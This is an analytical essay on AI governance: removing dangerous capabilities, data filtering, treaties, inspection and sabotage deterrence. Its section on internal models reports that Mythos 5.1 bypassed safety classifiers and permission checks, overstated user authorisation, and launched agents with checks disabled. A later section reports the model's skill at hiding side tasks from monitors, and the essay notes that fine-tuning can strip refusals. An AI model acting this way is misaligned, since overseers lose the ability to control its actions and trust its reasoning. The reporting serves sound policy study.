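Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that as Moonshot increased the post-training, the model got steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. The company removed both and kept the general programming material.

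Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
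| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The extra post-training added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but K3 had failed two thirds of them before the extra post-training. Most of the new hacking ability seems to have come from better programming ability, as the continuum view predicts.

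The experiment only partly tests removal, though, because Moonshot made its cuts after K3 had already learned from its original pretraining data. It therefore could not show what filtering from the start would achieve. The scores also don't measure how much the cuts reduced ordinary programming ability.

Moonshot wanted only to keep a model with public weights from extending what attackers could do, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. The cuts moved the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking code that nobody has reviewed for years. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models, because Moonshot used its own test. The weights came out on 4 November, so outsiders can now test the released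 version, but they still cannot test the version without the cuts.

K3's low score may have another explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, K3 may have learned little about hacking because Fable's classifiers blocked answers on that subject. Whatever the reason, the weakness lasted only a few months, until Moonshot trained the model harder.

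### A model that never read the biology

Filtering the data before training works better for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering could keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

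The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. That cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips and used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the main model.

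The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For another, they removed every document flagged by the word list alone, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in a later stage with more specialised text. For a third, they used the small language model to restore harmless documents in the later stage, so they removed only 5 per cent there. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

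The usual test of dangerous biology knowledge has multiple-choice questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for it. Random guessing should score 25 per cent, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model could not compare the answers with one another, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and on common sense stayed about the same.

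The filtered models could still use dangerous information, and did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model to scramble how it processes harmful material, helped reduce this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can already find the right passage gains less from having a model read it.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be safer than an ignorant one. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

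The main limit is scale. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The test also measured knowledge of facts, while a real attacker would need help with planning, troubleshooting and laboratory work. Filtering therefore looks promising for keeping particular facts out of a model, but there is little evidence yet on whether it can keep out skills.

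### Do removed abilities return?

The answer depends on how the developer removed the dangerous capabilities. Most commercial models still contain dangerous knowledge and are trained to refuse requests for it. Gomes cites the AI Security Institute's finding that a few minutes of further training on a few dozen examples can remove these refusals. This applies to some closed models too, because companies often let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. European guidelines put duties on people who modify a model only if the change is significant, and this kind of change is far too small to count.

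Knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data is harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking wore off even when the researchers trained the models on unrelated text, so a business adapting a model for its own use could undo that safeguard by accident. But no defence they tested held up when they both trained a model further and gave it documents on the subject.

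Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train these models. A group with more data and more chips could finish the training, just as a state with low-enriched uranium can finish enriching it. It would be useful to know how much work remains, but nobody has measured this for models near the frontier.

The evidence from specialised biological models is more discouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well a version with 7 billion weights modelled viral sequences and predicted the effects of mutations and the severity of disease, before and after further training. In some cases the model quickly gained the missing ability, and it seemed to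 have some relevant knowledge despite the exclusion. This may be because viruses have much in common with the organisms in the training data.

These models come closest to being a distinct artefact, since they have one field of use and few customers. *ViroBench* (Ouyang and Dong, 2026) compared such models on viral tasks and found that training on a wider range of species helped more than adding weights. A small model trained on varied data improved by 67.5 per cent over its original version. A rule about sensitive data could therefore reach models that a compute threshold misses. The paper also found that a generated sequence can look statistically plausible without being biologically functional, so a high score does not establish that a generated virus would work.

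### Which abilities can developers remove?

An ability is easier to remove if it depends on particular facts that few customers need. The table ranks some dangerous abilities from most to least removable. The first three rows are based on the experiments above, and the others are a judgement about how much each ability overlaps with ordinary work.

| Ability | How removable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling rare facts about pathogens | Most, if the developer filters before training | The facts sit in a small share of the documents, and other subjects barely suffer |
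| Predicting how viruses behave from their genes | Partly | Related knowledge survives, and further training can restore some of the rest |
| Breaking into software | A little | Most of it comes with skill at programming |
| Persuading or manipulating people | Hardly at all | Writers, teachers and salespeople want the same skill |
| Improving AI systems | Hardly at all | It consists largely of programming and running experiments |
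| Working alone on long tasks | Not from the weights | It is what customers pay for, although a company can refuse to connect the model to tools |

Developers also disagree about what to block. Anthropic lets any user ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, because defenders need this, but blocks other work that could help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described a first set of safeguards on requests for help developing frontier language models. It would be very hard to filter knowledge of how to build them out of a model that has to be good at software.

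Persuasion is also hard to measure. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusal training in a simulated influence campaign. The model's score was in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

### Nineteen days off the market

The US government has already imposed controls on finished AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after the date on their system card, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department issued the directive. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

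The withdrawal covered both Mythos and Fable, despite Fable's safeguards. An order against Mythos alone would have left the same weights in commercial use through Fable, and officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's classifiers. Covering both took a general-purpose product away from programmers and office workers for nineteen days.

When Fable 5 came back, users complained that it had become less capable. An outside tester took about a day to find that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So even when the government intervened in a model, the change customers noticed was in the software around it.

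An order like this works only if the developer still holds the only copies. No government could withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro now, because people all over the world can download it. The AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

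Of the five tests for a separable step, the finished model does best on whether the danger depends on it, because anyone who wants an AI system's help needs a model. It does badly on whether civilian users can do without it, because they use the same model. Outsiders can test a model on sale more easily than they can inspect a training run. But once a model is on sale, it may be too late to stop misuse, especially if the weights are public. An ability that only one company sells this year may also be free to download next year.

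### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. This makes the model non-commercial but doesn't in itself make it safer. Laboratories keep versions that they would not give to customers. During training, for instance, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards to find out what the model is capable of.

Staff also use new models before the public does, often on the company's own code. In that work, a model could help build its successor, and a mistake could affect the systems meant to contain it. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01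 per cent of the monitored outputs. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from asking it for help and competitors from training their own models on its answers. But it doesn't limit what the developer could do with the model, and it removes the outside testers and ordinary users who would notice problems. A secret enrichment plant similarly keeps inspectors out, but an AI laboratory can legally keep a model to itself.

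Under both views, a rule that applies only when a company sells a model would come too late, because the danger could arise in an internal model. If danger rises with general ability, the most dangerous model at any time is probably one that nobody outside the company that built it has used. If danger comes from a distinct kind of system, a laboratory could build the first one before it had any commercial model to compare it with.

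### Would superintelligence be different in kind?

A continuous scale can still have a useful dividing line. The IAEA's 20 per cent boundary for uranium is a convention, but it works fairly well because ordinary reactor fuel is enriched well below it and bomb material well above it, and inspectors can measure the difference. A line between commercial AI and superintelligence would need a similar gap between the systems customers use and dangerous ones, and a way to tell where a given model falls.

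Superintelligence could have different consequences from today's models for two reasons. One is that it could give its owner a lasting lead over rivals, as the AI Frontiers contributors concede. The stronger reason is that a system much better than its overseers at nearly everything might be able to deceive or evade them, so it could be dangerous even if its owner had good intentions.

The best argument for treating superintelligence as a distinct artefact is that governments would not have to judge anybody's purpose. Building the system would itself be the violation, as building a national enrichment plant would have been under the 1946 plan for atomic energy.

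But a gradual change in a system can suddenly change its consequences. The *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Models are approaching that point unevenly. Anthropic says its 5.2 models solved two open problems in black hole physics. In the biology exercise, one of those models overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. A developer might reach superintelligence by fixing such weaknesses one at a time, and each new model would look like a modest improvement on the last. Mowshowitz expects that some model will eventually bring a sudden change, and doubts that Anthropic's current tests would reveal it in advance.

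Aguirre's compute limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is easier to measure. When he proposed it, it was above the compute used by models on sale, but the strongest models now take roughly that much, so enforcing it today would restrict leading commercial products. Raising the limit would spare them, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need, and better algorithms would keep reducing that amount.

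Bengio's line between answering questions and pursuing goals does not depend on the amount of compute. It might hold up better as models grow, if developers could show that a system had no goals of its own, but current tests cannot show that reliably. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at carrying out hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, it would also be harder for an evaluator to judge from the model's visible reasoning whether it has goals.

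## What kinds of restraint remain if no single step can be isolated?

Governments can still restrain AI if they cannot isolate one dangerous step, but they have to restrict more commercial work or learn more about what their rivals are doing. The table compares four proposals on both counts.

| Response | What it asks of commercial AI | What states must be able to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the whole frontier | Stop training stronger models and keep nearly all AI chips in monitored sites | Small clusters of chips, disguised training and forbidden research |
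| Put auditors inside laboratories | Show a rival country's inspectors almost everything | The purpose of large experiments, and any undeclared laboratory |
| Require warning of large training runs | Declare the runs and accept monitoring | Undeclared runs, before they finish |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival | Nothing formally, but data centres become targets | Whether a rival is seeking dominance or running a business |

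### Limiting the whole frontier

In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing models. The United States and China would run the system together, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that did the monitoring.

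The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's strongest models. It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The drafters' notes contradict this article by describing runs in the same range as needing a report but no approval. MIRI kept the approval requirement in its May 2026 summary.

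Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they were, under monitoring. A university laboratory might have to move its chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

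The drafters chose the 16-chip limit so that nobody could easily complete a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips. An H100 peaks at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If 16 of them average half that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes:

10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

The drafters calculate that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years on 16 chips. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is much easier to break. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could download a powerful open-weight model and train it past that limit in about 73 days, or about seven months if the chips averaged 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

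The drafters estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. To keep the same protection, they would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four years, which is roughly the power of a home computer.

For this reason, the draft also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to monitor, and nobody in a member state could fund, teach or publish banned work.

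Research would be the hardest part to verify, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. The drafters suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They also want to reward scientists for doing other work, and cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

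Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. That was also the main attraction of the 1946 plan for international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. But the limits would stop a company from training a better office assistant as well as a state from training a weapon. Companies could still sell answers from existing models. The two governments could also cap the number of chips that factories make each year.

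Existing models are a bigger problem for the draft. In August 2025, it described them as not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence just by running. It acknowledges that if a model could largely automate AI development, a treaty would have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive monitoring. METR's conclusion that AI help probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that such models may already exist. The draft requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. Applied strictly, that rule could end much of the commercial service the draft was meant to preserve.

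In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on the chips themselves. Manufacturers would build in limits on training or make chips depend on a licence. Governments would also keep a registry of chips, check buyers' identities and set production quotas. Regulators could lower the compute threshold when a model matched earlier results with less compute. This would help the limit keep up with better algorithms, but only after someone had trained the more efficient model and let regulators test it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

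Either plan needs governments that want to stop. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* questions whether the world still has the political capacity to stop. MIRI agrees that the will is missing today, but thinks a crisis or a surge of public support could create it quickly.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Governments could restrict a narrower range of work if inspectors could observe it from the inside. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A week later, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the necessary tools already exist.

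Under one proposal, called "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read but not change internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question staff, examine the machines and use AI to search the records for violations. Companies already hold much of this evidence because they log their experiments, and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes.

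Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are meant to make models more capable. They could enforce limits on how long agents work alone, or a rule that only a person can start a training run. They could also test a model before and after post-training and block its release if it has improved too much. Work on safety or medicine could continue.

This approach suits automated AI research, because inspectors could read the agents' instructions. Customers could keep using the products they already had. The main drawback for companies would be having to show their methods to a rival state.

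Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, because staff change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe employees or hack networks. Their reply understates how much more an inspector would learn. A spy might get parts of a method, while an inspector could search the complete record of what worked and what failed. Anthropic redacted evidence of this kind from METR's report.

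Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build better ones, whereas AI work logs contain the methods for building better models.

To find hidden laboratories, the MIRI researchers would require chip companies to hand over production and sales records, then compare the total with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check. Together, these methods would probably expose a secret project as large as a frontier laboratory. But the researchers are unsure whether governments could locate sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

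Choussat and Khoja expect that China would have a strong incentive to accept inspection if the United States slowed its own companies first and offered the same access in return. They reason that mass unemployment or an out-of-control AI system would hurt both countries, whoever built the system. Their argument is less persuasive for a military lead, which would benefit the state that held it.

### Warning without limits

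A more modest agreement, like the treaty Daley imagines between the United States and China, would let both sides train whatever they liked as long as they declared their largest runs and allowed monitoring. A company could train an AI office assistant of any size once it had declared the run.

Monitoring would give each government time to prepare and less reason to panic over rumours. But Daley points out that if monitors discover a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, they have supplied information but no warning. The largest sites could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in days, so monitoring would have to be almost continuous. Daley recommends a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with penalties such as closer inspection or losing access to the other side's market.

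The agreement also depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. That condition is harder to meet if automated research lets a leader pull further ahead.

The official steps of autumn 2026 are weaker than this. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call focuses on models and incidents and sets no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

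On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The call, as reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026), covers AI risks in general, so governments would still have to decide what the overseers should inspect.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that thinks a rival could win lasting dominance through AI may want to stop it, with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with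 cyberattacks on the training run and go as far as missile strikes on the data centre.

MAIM requires almost nothing of commercial developers in normal times. But a rival must be able to tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from an ordinary one, or it may attack a company that is only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to develop ways of telling the two apart. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

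Satellite photographs of Colossus 1 would look much the same whether it was training a new model or answering questions for Claude's users, so watching a building is not enough to tell which it is doing. Even if a rival correctly concluded that a site was training a dangerous model, attacking it might also cut off thousands of ordinary customers.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. The opposite mistake is to miss a new algorithm that lets a rival advance without an unusual number of chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in this way in January 2025.

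Arnold adds that a breakthrough might happen faster than spies can report it, and that the work might be spread over many laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress also resembles stealing its methods, so the monitoring could increase tension. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

Other critics doubt that the threat would work even with good information. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies another assumption, that rivals can monitor some level of AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common belief that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in time.

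Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state threatened with sabotage may continue its AI programme and hope that the sabotage fails, because giving up the programme would be about as bad for it as having a rival destroy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so they do better to discuss red lines, escalate in steps and accept some verification. A threat that fails to stop a rival can still make it spend money on defences and choose less risky methods.

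Their main red line is fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research where AI assists people. They cite forecasts that autonomous research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is.

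Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a race would tempt states to use sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea. Their comparison with cyberattacks is weaker. Everyone would notice if an attack cut off a country's electricity, but a laboratory could move from assisted to autonomous research without any visible change. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

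MAIM has been compared with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The attackers in Iran knew where the plants were and had inspectors' measurements, but the IAEA still lost track of the uranium afterwards. States that attacked an AI project would probably have weaker evidence, and the developer could have copied the model's weights to another country beforehand.

The MIRI draft also permits cyber or military attacks on projects developing superintelligence, as a last resort. Its advantage over MAIM is that a government could usually identify a definite breach before attacking, such as an undeclared cluster or a refused inspection. Under MAIM, the case for an attack might rest on one government's estimate of another's intentions.

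Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. That could make an early attack less tempting, but the strategy also aims to protect American technological progress, so it would do little to slow development.

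### Banning a purpose

Governments have banned chemical and biological weapons without isolating a dangerous step, which is a serious objection to the idea that controlling AI requires isolating one. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. This rule allows a town to keep chlorine for treating its water but prohibits an army from putting it in shells.

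An AI treaty could similarly forbid states from using AI to design pathogens or attack power grids, without limiting chips or models. This would restrict commercial AI much less than any limit on training would.

The chemical treaty restricts purposes, but it also lists particular chemicals. A state may keep no more than a tonne of the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection. Sarin has almost no commercial use, so a large stock is strong evidence of a weapons programme. States also declared 97 plants that had produced chemical weapons, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. There is no comparable list of dangerous AI models, since the ability to attack software comes largely from skill at programming.

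Biological equipment is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than a stock of sarin because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Concerns about trade secrets hindered efforts to add inspections to the biological treaty, as did disagreements between states over export controls and research on defences against biological attack. The Soviet violations show that a ban defined by purpose can leave a large secret programme undetected.

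How well such a ban can work also depends on the danger it targets. A state gains little from helping terrorists make a pathogen, so it may keep a promise not to do so even if others cannot easily check. A lasting military lead would be far more tempting, and Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a ban on seeking one would need much closer monitoring.

Loss of control is a different problem because it can happen without anyone having a forbidden purpose. A 1995 agreement bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The MIRI drafters point out that it does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. This gap matters little for lasers, because the harm comes from using them. But a ban on misuse would not prevent the harm if developers lost control of a superintelligent system while building or testing it.

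A ban on certain uses of AI could still accompany the other forms of restraint. MIRI's proposed path to a treaty begins with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments could make this promise before agreeing on how to monitor data centres. In the next stage, they would tell each other about major training runs, and they would negotiate limits only later.
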